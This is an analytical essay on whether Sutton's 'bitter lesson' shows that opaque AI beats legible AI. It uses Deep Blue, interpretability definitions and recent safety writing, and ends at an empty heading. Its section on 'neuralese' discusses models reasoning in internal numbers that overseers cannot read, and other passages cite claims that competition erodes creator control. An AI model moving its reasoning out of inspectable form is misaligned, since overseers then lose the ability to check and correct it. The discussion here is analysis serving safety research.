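# Does the Bitter Lesson Show That Opaque AI Beats Legible AI? Hand-Coded Knowledge and Interpretability in the History of Compute Scaling

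## What Sutton's essay says, and two ways to sort AI systems

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that can use ever more computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in what people know about the problem. The name comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Its author, Rich Sutton, is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. Sutton drew the claim from seventy years of AI research and meant it as a warning to colleagues who, he thought, kept making the same mistake.

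Some readers draw a second lesson from the same history, that opaque AI beats legible AI. Many of the winners, especially large neural networks, work in ways nobody can follow in detail, while the losers, full of hand-written rules, look like systems a person could read. These readers conclude that a developer who insists on understanding a system will fall behind one who doesn't. That would be bad news for the part of AI safety research that relies on people inspecting the systems they build. But the second lesson follows from the first only if sorting systems by where their knowledge comes from gives the same groups as sorting them by how well a person can follow them.

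### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades (a generalised form of Moore's law), but a researcher in the middle of a project hardly notices the fall. If the price halves every two years, to take a round figure, the same money buys about 2.8 times as much computation after a three-year project and about a thousand times as much after twenty years. Within the project, adding knowledge of the domain is one of the few ways to get a better program, and it works. Over twenty years, the advantage from that knowledge has to be weighed against a thousandfold increase in computation that only some methods can use.

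Sutton says that search and learning are the two kinds of method that can make use of more computation. Search means trying out many possibilities and comparing them, and learning means adjusting a program in the light of data or experience. Sutton grants that domain knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks that in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, they get attached to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method until extra computation no longer helps it much. As a result, he reports, built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from the opposing approach.

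Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit the special structure of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then extended the trend. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. These networks build in little beyond convolution (applying the same small filter across an image) and a few invariances.

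In rough notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" comes without a date. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses, and admits it is only a guess, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the earlier program that beat Kasparov, if someone had tried it in 1997. If he is right, the lesson describes a long-run tendency and gives little help in choosing a method for the next five years.

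### What the essay leaves out

Throughout *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton contrasts human knowledge of a domain with general methods that use computation. The essay does not use the words opacity, transparency or interpretability, or discuss whether people can follow the winning programs.

Sutton uses the phrase "human understanding" twice, once about chess and once about Go, and both times he means what people understand about the game. The defeated chess researchers knew a great deal about chess and had tried to put that knowledge into their programs. Sutton doesn't discuss whether anybody understood the programs themselves, though a hurried reader could misread the phrase that way. In the paragraph on speech he writes "human knowledge" instead, with phonemes and the vocal tract as examples.

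Some of his remarks even lean towards a kind of legibility. He calls the search-based approach to chess "simpler" than its rivals, and he complains that built-in knowledge complicates methods. In the essay's last sentence he objects that building in our discoveries makes it harder "to see how the discovering process can be done". He wants people to see the general procedure by which a system finds things out.

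The passage that best supports an opaque reading comes just before that. Sutton's second general point is that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents, such as simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. On its face, this advice applies to interpreting trained systems as well as to programming knowledge into them. Someone who hopes to find a tidy representation of space inside a trained network is also looking for a simple way to think about the contents of a mind, and Sutton seems to be saying that this hope is misplaced.

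Sutton then says that the complexity belongs to the outside world, so its contents "are not what should be built in"; researchers should instead build the methods that can find and capture it. His advice is about what designers should build and what they should leave the program to learn. Someone could still use his premise about complexity to argue that any capable system must be hard to read, but that argument needs further steps that Sutton doesn't supply. He also never says that a system gains strength from being hard to read.

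Sutton's later public statements are mostly about where knowledge comes from, and he criticizes large language models (LLMs) for how they get theirs. (An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT.) The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported on one of his lectures and on his view that LLMs are a "dead end" for superintelligence. He puts his hopes in agents that keep learning from experience after their release. *Richard Sutton*, his 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, has the heading "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled". He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, says the company is building agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

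One later work seems to touch on interpretability. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) forecasts agents that reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from experience. The chatbot Grok's summary of the paper, *“Era of Experience” (MIT) by Grok*, lists among the risks that such agents may "be harder to interpret". A chatbot's summary is weak evidence of what Sutton thinks, but this one treats poor legibility as a possible drawback of changing where the agents' knowledge comes from, not as the reason for their ability.

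### Where a system's knowledge comes from

Knowledge can get into an AI system through hand-coding, search or learning. For example, a programmer can hand-code the value of a rook in a chess position by typing in a number. With search, the program can try out continuations to determine what the rook achieves. With learning, it can start with an arbitrary number and adjust it over many thousands of games.

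Real systems mix the routes. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it also scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which, as Nielsen points out, came from expert knowledge of chess. People also built convolution, a very general idea about images, into vision networks by hand. Systems therefore differ in how much of their knowledge comes from each route, and so can the parts of a single program.

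Language models are hard to place in this scheme. Nobody hand-coded into them that Paris is in France or how to apologize, but people wrote nearly everything they learned from. Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, discusses this problem in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Rogers asks whose knowledge Sutton means. The essay is clearly about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that comes from the training data.

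Rogers's case rests on a difference between games and language. A Go program can generate as much new experience as its owners can pay for, all of the same quality, and can direct its search for more. Text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers argues that synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, because the model that generates it also learned from human text. She also compares the practice of choosing training data to do well on particular benchmarks with old-fashioned symbolic AI, since engineers who once wrote hundreds of patterns now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. She argues that scaling has made the field more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and left researchers with less control over it.

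Sutton partly agrees. In a passage Rogers quotes from the Dwarkesh interview, he calls it an "interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

A language model is best classified as learned, even though it learned from human material, because *The Bitter Lesson* is about how a system acquires its knowledge, not where the material came from. Rogers also distinguishes two readings of the lesson that circulate among researchers, neither of which concerns whether people can understand the resulting system. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need.

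### Procedure, trace and reason

"Legible" is ambiguous, as are related words such as "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the term covered several ideas. It helps to distinguish three things that a person might want to follow.

A system can be legible at one of three levels and opaque at the others. The first is the procedure, the general algorithm that the system runs on any input. The second is the trace, the record of steps behind a particular output, which a person or another program may be able to check. The third is the reason, which explains why that output is right, or why the system chose it, briefly enough for a person to grasp.

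Lipton divides the ground differently, into three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A model has it if a person can take in the whole model at once, or could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. In effect, the procedure and the trace must both be small enough for one person to follow. Lipton notes that the two can differ in size. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have too many branches to read as a whole, even though any single case passes through only a few of them and so has a trace that is easy to read.

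*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". People need terms they understand to give a short reason, but such terms don't guarantee that the reason is correct. Lipton gives the example of a linear model, which adds up weighted factors. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so two versions that both look readable can suggest opposite conclusions.

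*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Algorithmic transparency requires more than legibility of procedure, which can be very easy to achieve. The recipe for training a neural network is short, and so is the recipe for running one (multiply, add, apply a simple function, repeat). A student can read both in an afternoon and still have no idea why the trained network gives a particular answer.

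These definitions don't favour hand-written systems. Lipton says that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This gives good reason to doubt the assumption that the systems that lost in Sutton's history were readable because people wrote them.

### A robot and a human at the chessboard

The levels can diverge widely, as an exchange on an online forum shows. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan (2020) argues for what he calls mechanistic transparency, an understanding of a program's internal structure and of how it will behave on any input. A commenter asked why such understanding should be worth more than knowing why a system did one particular thing, and imagined a human playing chess against a robot that runs minimax.

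Minimax is an old and simple search algorithm. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and gives each final position a score with an evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores a position without searching further. Then it works backwards. Where it is the program's turn, the position takes the highest value among the available moves; where it is the opponent's turn, the lowest:

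- *V(s)* = *e(s)* if the search stops at position *s*, where *e* is the evaluation function;
- *V(s)* = the maximum of *V* over the next positions, if the program is to move;
- *V(s)* = the minimum of *V* over the next positions, if the opponent is to move.

Suppose the program has two moves and searches only one reply ahead. After move A, the opponent can choose between positions that score +3 and −5 for the program. After move B, the choice is between 0 and +1. Assuming the opponent picks the lower score, A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, so the program plays B. With a tree this small, the trace is very nearly the reason for the choice, which is that A allows a worse reply than B does.

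In the commenter's story, somebody asks the human chess player about moving a queen into enemy territory. The human saw no route to checkmate but "just wanted to get more aggressive" and planned to bring up a bishop next. The robot, asked about a rook move, replies that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and that this one had the smallest possible loss under its scoring system. The commenter asks which answer is more useful to someone looking for the player's mistakes.

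The figure is invented but realistic. If each side has 31 legal moves at every turn, looking four half-moves ahead produces 923,521 lines of play. A second program could check them all almost at once. At one second each, a person would need about 255 hours to go through the robot's 918,912 items.

So the robot's procedure is perfectly legible, and its trace is legible to anyone with a computer. But it offers almost no reason for its moves, because the answer to any question about one would be "It had the smallest loss." The human gives a reason that any club player can follow and argue with, but can't provide a procedure or a full trace.

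Filan answered that the human's reply "better reveals chess mistakes" and the robot's better reveals cognitive ones. The human's is more likely to reveal a specific misjudgement about chess, which a stronger player could correct. The robot's is easier to analyse mathematically, carries over to other positions and is less likely to be made up afterwards. It also suggests searching further ahead as a direct improvement.

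The worry about made-up answers applies to any stated reason, including a person's. Lipton observes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. The human player may sincerely report wanting to be aggressive when something else caused the queen move. A stated reason can be short and clear but false, whereas a complete trace at least shows what the program did.

### Crossing the two distinctions

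Filan's post is also an early application of the bitter lesson to legibility, and he doesn't conclude that opaque systems win. He infers from Sutton's essay that a model that is both very transparent and capable may be hard to design by hand. He therefore proposes training for transparency by rewarding a network for being easy to understand, ideally with little or no loss in performance. This would work only if some learned systems can be more legible than others. Commenters doubted that the loss in performance would be small.

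In the same discussion, a second commenter offered the laptop as an example from the other side. People design laptops to be understandable, but the commenter did not understand how one works at a mechanistic level, despite a lot of training in computer science. Filan replied that nobody needs to hold the whole machine in mind. He thought it was enough that the companies that make laptops understand the sub-systems and how they combine. The commenter agreed and dropped the example. It is still a useful complication, because an organisation may be able to follow a machine piece by piece even if no single member could follow it from end to end.

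The grid below sorts four systems by the main source of their knowledge and by legibility at the level of the reason.

| Main source of knowledge | A person can grasp the reason for an output | A person mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | MYCIN | XCON in its later years |
| Found by search or learned from data | FICO credit score | The language model behind ChatGPT |

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics and could display the hand-written rules behind its advice. XCON, which worked out configurations for computer orders, also ran on hand-written rules, but it grew to thousands of them, and its own maintainers found it hard to follow how they interacted. The FICO score, which American lenders use to judge borrowers, comes from a statistical model whose weights are learned from data. According to Lipton, the company cites interpretability as a reason for choosing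 this model. A borrower can see that late payments or a high debt ratio lowered the score. The model is not entirely learned, since people chose the factors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that developers of language models cannot predict some kinds of harmful behaviour because of "our inability to understand models' internal mechanisms".

Every cell of the grid contains a system, so the source of a system's knowledge does not by itself determine how legible the system is. But the grid does not show which cells contain the most capable systems. Someone who holds the opaque reading can accept all four entries and still reply that the strongest general-purpose systems of the 2020s are all in the bottom-right cell.

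## The step from "general methods win" to "opaque systems win"

Sutton's claim is about where a system's knowledge comes from, so a reader who finishes with a claim about opacity has added something along the way. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. General methods that exploit growing computation have, in the long run, beaten methods built on hand-coded knowledge.
2. Systems built on hand-coded knowledge are legible.
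3. General methods produce opaque systems.
4. Therefore opaque systems beat legible systems.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers make similar ones, but no prominent author appears to set out all four steps or to defend the slogan in step 4 based on Sutton's history alone.

Only step 1 comes from Sutton. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how well people can follow each kind of system, and step 1 supports neither. Someone could accept everything in *The Bitter Lesson* and still think the old rule-based programs were hard to follow, or that a search program is easy to read.

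### What would follow if every step were true

If steps 2 and 3 hold without exception, step 4 correctly describes the past, in which the winners were opaque and the losers were legible. But people who worry about falling behind need a stronger claim, that making a system more legible will reduce its performance. Under step 2, hand-coded systems are legible. The stronger claim requires the converse, that *only* hand-coded systems are legible, so that anyone who wants legibility has to give up general methods. The FICO credit score, a learned model with readable reasons, is a small counterexample.

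The word "legible" can also change meaning between steps 2 and 3, and the inference works only if both steps are true under the same meaning. Step 2 is most convincing to someone who pictures a single rule, such as "if the infection is of this type, consider that drug", which gives a short reason for an output. If legibility means having such reasons, step 3 is plausible for large neural networks, but step 2 becomes doubtful for a program with thousands of interacting rules. If it means having a readable procedure, step 3 is false for minimax, which can be stated in three lines.

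### Two properties that changed together

A perfect historical record would leave a further problem. Imagine that in every contest a general, opaque program beat a hand-coded, legible one. Let *g* be 1 for a program that uses a general method and 0 for a hand-coded one, and let *o* be 1 for an opaque program and 0 for a legible one. In the simplest possible model, a program's score is

score = *c* + *a*·*g* + *b*·*o*

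where *c* is a baseline, *a* is the benefit of using a general method and *b* is the benefit of being opaque. The losers all score *c* and the winners all score *c* + *a* + *b*. If the winners lead by 100 points, then *a* + *b* = 100, and the record contains no further information about the split. Perhaps *a* is 100 and *b* is zero. Perhaps each is 50. Perhaps *a* is 130 and *b* is −30, in which case opacity was a handicap that the winners overcame. A thousand more contests of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely and leave the split as uncertain as before.

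Statisticians call this confounding. The usual remedy is to find cases where one property appears without the other, such as a learned system that people can follow or a hand-coded one that they can't.

Historically, the winning systems differed from the losing ones in more than two properties. They usually had more computation, and often more data and money. They also didn't always replace hand-coded knowledge with learned knowledge. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with the help of custom-built chess chips and detailed expert rules. One rule that Nielsen quotes treats certain pawns as "semi-transparent" to a rook on the same file. Anyone who credits that victory to opacity has to explain why the chips, the search or the rook rule wasn't responsible.

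Opacity is also an odd candidate for a cause of better performance, because it depends on the reader as well as the machine. If somebody published a complete and readable account of a trained network, the network would become more legible without any change to its weights. Its test scores would stay the same, although an opponent in a game might exploit the account. A defender of the opaque reading therefore has to argue either that something else produces both the capability and the difficulty of reading, or that the effort to make a system legible forces developers into weaker designs. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but a list of victories by opaque systems is not enough to establish either.

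### How close the published versions come

Casual summaries that slip from "general methods win" to "opaque systems win" are easy to find. An unsigned glossary entry on the website Envisioning, for example, reports that Sutton blames a bias towards human-crafted solutions over ones that work better but are less transparent. The remark about transparency is the glossary's addition.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came closer to stating the slogan himself. His essay *Software 2.0* (2017) describes neural networks as a new kind of software, in which the programmer specifies some desired behaviour and an optimiser finds the weights, which he calls a "human unfriendly language". He expects that in many applications people will have to choose between "a 90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't". The second model makes a tenth as many errors, and most businesses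 would find that hard to refuse. But Karpathy offers the figures as an illustration, and they don't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model we understand. If the 90% model is hand-written and the 99% model is learned, they differ in how they were made as well as in whether we understand them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses the bitter lesson explicitly and more carefully. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he complains that most people in AI have given up trying to understand minds and now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He thinks the lesson suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably remain one that "doesn't shed much light on how those systems work", but he denies that it teaches "that there's nothing to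 learn" about how AI systems solve problems internally.

His claim is about the speed of research. Understanding a system takes time, and a developer can make progress without it. This could be true even if legibility didn't make the finished system any weaker, because a company could still skip the work of understanding to save time.

Soares expects better understanding to make systems more capable. He predicts that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences, which he presumes is inefficient and error-prone. Once people untangle it, he thinks, the system will reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. He guesses that the first big gains in capability from such work will come before the first big gains in safety, which is one of his reasons for pessimism. In the notation above, he suspects that *b* is negative. He offers no experiment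 to support this prediction, but it shows that a person can take the bitter lesson seriously, expect opaque systems to keep winning for now, and still regard their opacity as a defect.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in his lecture slides *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition "has been eroding creator control". He applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems on the grounds that they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and people copy some versions more than others. On the same slide as the quotation, he traces a sequence from hand-designed systems, through features designed by experts and features learned from labelled data, to unsupervised learning and eventually self-improvement.

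Those stages differ almost entirely in where the knowledge came from. Hendrycks says creators are losing control, but control is also distinct from legibility, and either can exist without the other. A meteorologist, for example, can understand a hurricane without controlling it. His evolutionary framing also allows for opacity to have spread without being useful itself. In genetics, a variant that does nothing useful can become common because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. Opacity may have spread through AI in the same way, because it came with learning. It would still be a problem for anyone who has to oversee the resulting systems, but engineers might be able to separate it from learning.

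The closest statement to "opaque systems win" comes from *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote for the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025: "Complexity makes AIs more powerful, but less transparent." They also cite a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman for the view that opaque, complex machine-learning systems are far more powerful than neat statistical formulas. But they treat complexity as a common cause of power and opacity, and they argue for this from the nature of complex systems, without using Sutton's history. Whether a system must be hard to read to be competent in a complex world is a separate question from what the record of past contests shows. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want people to try to understand AI, but they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of explaining models neuron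 by neuron.

### Why the reading matters to people who expect a race

If opacity itself makes AI systems stronger, companies or states in a race will always have a reason to abandon designs that people can understand. A safety policy that depends on such designs would last only until a competitor dropped it.

The dispute over "neuralese" is a current example. Many language models now solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, which people or other programs can inspect. A model that reasons in neuralese would pass its internal numbers from one step to the next over long stretches without turning them into words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post from the research group Aether, collects reasons for and against expecting AI companies to make the switch. According to the post, companies are unlikely to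 keep using visible reasoning for long if neuralese models turn out to be much more capable. One commenter predicts that every company would adopt such a breakthrough once it had reduced the immediate side effects to the usual level.

Both predictions depend on neuralese having a large advantage, and the post looks for that advantage in how the models work. A word or word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. Forcing every long chain of reasoning through words may therefore discard a great deal of information. This is the right kind of argument for claiming that legibility hurts performance, because a model that reasons in words and one that reasons in neuralese would both get their knowledge by learning and would differ only in how readable their reasoning is.

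The same post also gives a reason for the readable design's success that fits Sutton's argument. A standard language model can process all the words of a training text in parallel, which uses computing hardware very efficiently. A model that passes its hidden state from word to word has to work through the text in order. So in this case the method that could use more computation during training also left a more readable trace, although the written steps need not reflect everything the model computed. The post lists commercial reasons to keep the written steps too, because developers and customers use them to find bugs and companies use them to detect misuse. Another commenter suggests that readable reasoning could itself improve capability, because a model could review its steps, find the mistake and train on a corrected version.

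None of these considerations settles which design will win, but they are the ones that matter, and a forecaster who answers the question by citing "the bitter lesson" has skipped them.

### Two direct denials

Some critics of interpretability research, the study of how trained models work inside, make an argument similar to the opaque reading. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, describes it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). The critics argue that simple systems that scale always beat highly customised systems informed by human knowledge, and that proposals from interpretability research will lose in the end because they are customised in this way. Potts separates this objection from the view that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, and answers the two differently.

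He answers the bitter-lesson objection by denying that work informed by interpretability has to be highly customised. His example is positional encodings in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer compares the words in a text with one another, but the basic comparison ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. Early designs fixed this by giving each absolute position (first, second and so on) its own numerical marker. A model trained only on short texts has therefore not been trained on the marker for position 5,000. Relative schemes make the comparison between positions *m* and *n* depend on the distance *m* − *n*, so words 10 and 13 have the same relative position as words 5,010 and 5,013.

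According to Potts, researchers found the limits of absolute encodings and the better alternatives by carefully studying the transformer and what it had learned, and the new schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough. He says the work involved "no human priors", which slightly overstates the case, because a relative scheme builds in the idea that distance matters. But that assumption about sequences is very general, comparable to convolution for images, and much less specific than a list of facts about English.

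The example answers the objection Potts describes, since people studied a model and the result was a more scalable method. But it doesn't show that the new models were easier to understand, and Potts says the research was interpretability only "in a broad sense". He argues that understanding models helps people build AI, and someone could agree with that while expecting the strongest systems to stay opaque.

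The other denial comes from *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The paper proposes using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on texts that do basic maths in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into parts that correspond to labelled features inside the network, so that a developer can see that the model is learning both things and, with a suitable algorithm, keep only the maths. Simply deleting the pirate part of the update fails, because the model still learns to talk like a pirate in another way.

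The essay says this method is not a way of writing neural networks by hand or building in human heuristics. It places the method on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because the extra computation goes into backpropagation, the general procedure by which neural networks learn. It also describes a large middle ground, which the opaque reading leaves out, between accepting any learned program that gives the right outputs and knowing how to write the program oneself.

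A strict follower of Sutton might object that choosing what a model may learn is another way for people to build in their own knowledge. Whether it is probably depends on what they choose. A developer who removed every line of reasoning that looked unfamiliar would be imposing a theory of arithmetic, but removing a pirate accent does not. Goodfire expects its approach to make much better use of computation, but it supports this with argument and small demonstrations, and it calls the pirate case a toy example that other techniques might solve.

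### A test for the cases

The effects of legibility and the source of knowledge can be separated by varying one while holding the other fixed. Comparing two learned systems, one readable and one opaque, isolates *b*. If the opaque system does better, the difference is the performance lost to legibility. Comparing two equally legible systems, one hand-coded and one learned, isolates *a*, the quantity Sutton's essay is about.

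The two systems should also have similar computation, data and engineering effort, and the comparison should specify the level at which one is more legible. Scale also matters because a performance loss that is trivial in a small model could grow in a large one. Researchers can now run the first comparison deliberately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares learned models with and without a readable component over a thousandfold range of computation and finds a small, fixed shift in how they scale. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" at the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

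Older systems rarely come in such matched pairs, but they can still rule out some explanations. If a hand-coded system had become unreadable before it lost, its legibility can't explain the defeat. If a winning program kept a readable procedure when a learned component replaced a hand-coded one, the gain didn't require making the procedure opaque. A single legible winner refutes the claim that opaque systems always win, but we would need a matched opaque rival to tell whether legibility had hurt that winner's performance.

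## Deep Blue: large-scale search with a hand-written evaluation

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, is the first winner in Sutton's history. It ran alpha-beta, a faster version of the minimax algorithm that the robot used in the chessboard story. Alpha-beta gives the same answer as minimax, and a person can work through it with a pencil if the tree is small.

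### A search small enough to do by hand

Suppose the program can choose between moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function would score the nine resulting positions like this, with higher numbers better for the program:

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +7 | −3 | −3 |
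| C | +5 | 0 | +8 | 0 |

Minimax scores all nine positions, assumes the opponent will pick the lowest number in each row, and plays A. Alpha-beta works through the same tree from left to right:

1. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +2. The program can now count on at least +2, and programmers call this guaranteed minimum alpha.
2. The first reply to B scores +1. Since the opponent could choose that reply, B is worth +1 at most. That is already worse than A, so the program skips B's other two replies.
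3. The first reply to C scores +5, which leaves C in the running. The second scores 0, so C can't beat A either, and the program skips the third.

The program has scored six positions instead of nine. In deeper trees it also keeps a number called beta, the highest score the opponent has to allow. If a position is worth more than beta to the program, the search drops it, because the opponent would have avoided it earlier.

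The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had searched B first, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. Alpha-beta also establishes only that B is worth at most +1, which is enough to reject it, and never computes its exact value of −3. So the trace of an alpha-beta search can prove that the chosen move is best, given the scores, without showing how bad the rejected moves were.

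### More computation and a longer trace

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead *d* plies (a ply is one move by one side) gives about 35<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play. That is 1.5 million lines at four plies and about 3.4 billion billion at twelve. If alpha-beta always tried the best move first, it would need to score only about 2 × 35<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions, or 3.7 billion at twelve plies. Deep Blue averaged about 126 million positions a second during the match. At that speed, a twelve-ply search would take half a minute with perfect pruning and about 850 years with none.

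No program orders its moves perfectly, and Deep Blue also followed some lines much deeper than others. Three of its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that a three-minute search covered all moves to an average depth of about 12.2 plies.

A programmer can make alpha-beta search twelve plies deep instead of four by changing one number. The procedure stays as easy to read as before, but even with perfect pruning, the execution trace becomes 1.5 million times longer and so harder to follow.

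Even Deep Blue's designers found its moves hard to explain. *Scientific American* interviewed them three weeks after Kasparov beat an earlier version of the machine in February 1996, and Horgan published the interview as *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. When an IBM publicist suggested that they explain some of the machine's moves, Campbell said this was hard because each came from a search of 20 billion moves "or something like that". Hsu added that they could see only one line. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, explained that the computer printed only the principal line, the sequence of moves the search had found to be best for both sides.

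A person reading one position per second would need more than 600 years to read the 20 billion positions searched for a single move. Storing them at 30 bytes each would have taken 600 gigabytes, when an ordinary hard disk held only a few gigabytes.

Deep Blue's search also might not be repeatable, whereas the textbook search gives the same trace every time someone works through it with pencil and paper. Many processors shared Deep Blue's search, and Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently if restarted from the same position.

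### What people put into the machine

The 1997 machine was an IBM computer with 30 processors controlling 480 custom chess chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The processors handled the first part of each search and passed positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies and scored the results.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the evaluation function as essentially a sum. The chip recognised roughly 8,000 features, and each one it found in a position added to the score or subtracted from it. Some features were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. The values of others depended on which pieces remained on the board. For example, an exposed king counted for less once most of the attacking pieces had gone. The designers created and adjusted most of the features and weights by hand, though they used automatic tools for some.

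Grandmasters also contributed to Deep Blue. Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, prepared an opening book that gave moves for about 4,000 positions. For positions outside the book, the machine could consult statistics from 700,000 past games. It also had tables of exact results for every ending with five or fewer pieces.

The team added much of this knowledge because the 1996 machine had lost. Hsu told Spicer (2005), in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, that the earlier machine had lacked chess knowledge and that a grandmaster probed for weaknesses while the team added it. The grandmaster was Benjamin, whom IBM hired full-time to test and develop the program's chess knowledge, according to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The project had initially emphasized search speed, according to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. One of Hsu's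 first goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster.

### Whether the search or the knowledge won

Deep Blue, the first winner Sutton describes, therefore combined a general method that could use more computation with a great deal of hand-coded knowledge. Sutton mentions its "special hardware and software" but not the 8,000 features or the grandmasters. Retellings sharpen the contrast between search and knowledge. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* describes brute-force search on specialised hardware triumphing over knowledge-based approaches, and gives no hint that IBM employed a grandmaster.

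Sutton's defenders can reasonably reply that the search made the difference. Nearly every chess program had some hand-written evaluation, so having one can't explain why Deep Blue won. The approach that lost was the attempt to make a program choose moves by judgement, as a person does. Hoane told Horgan that such techniques had "failed miserably". Hsu gave a talk on the chips titled *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, with a footnote admitting that he had known "close to nothing".

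The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* cites a rough estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that each extra ply adds 50 to 70 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. With perfect pruning, one more ply takes about six times as much computation (the square root of 35). Hsu's thousandfold speed-up would therefore add almost four plies, or roughly 195 to 270 Elo points. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points in a match.

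The same arithmetic gives the defenders less support when applied to the year between the two matches. The designers roughly doubled the machine's speed, which on this estimate is worth only 20 to 27 points. They also redesigned the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Deep Blue went from losing 4–2 to winning 3½–2½, a change of about 180 rating points. Six games are far too few to measure playing strength, and chance could account for most of the difference. But the improvement is not evidence that the added knowledge was useless. To separate the contributions of speed and evaluation, someone would have to run the 1997 machine with a crude evaluation, such as a count of the pieces, and compare the results.

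The defenders' version of the lesson is still believable. A chip designer could double the speed of the search without learning more chess, while each improvement to the evaluation took someone's time and expertise. That fits a claim about the long run, which is weaker than the claim that a program without human knowledge beat programs that had it.

Deep Blue's search algorithm, which is the general method, is much easier to understand than its hand-coded evaluation function, so the hand-coded part of a system isn't always the more readable part. A chess player could understand many of the evaluation function's features one at a time, including the rook rule that Nielsen quotes. But a total score could combine thousands of features, which left no short explanation for why one position scored higher than another.

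### The rook move in game 1

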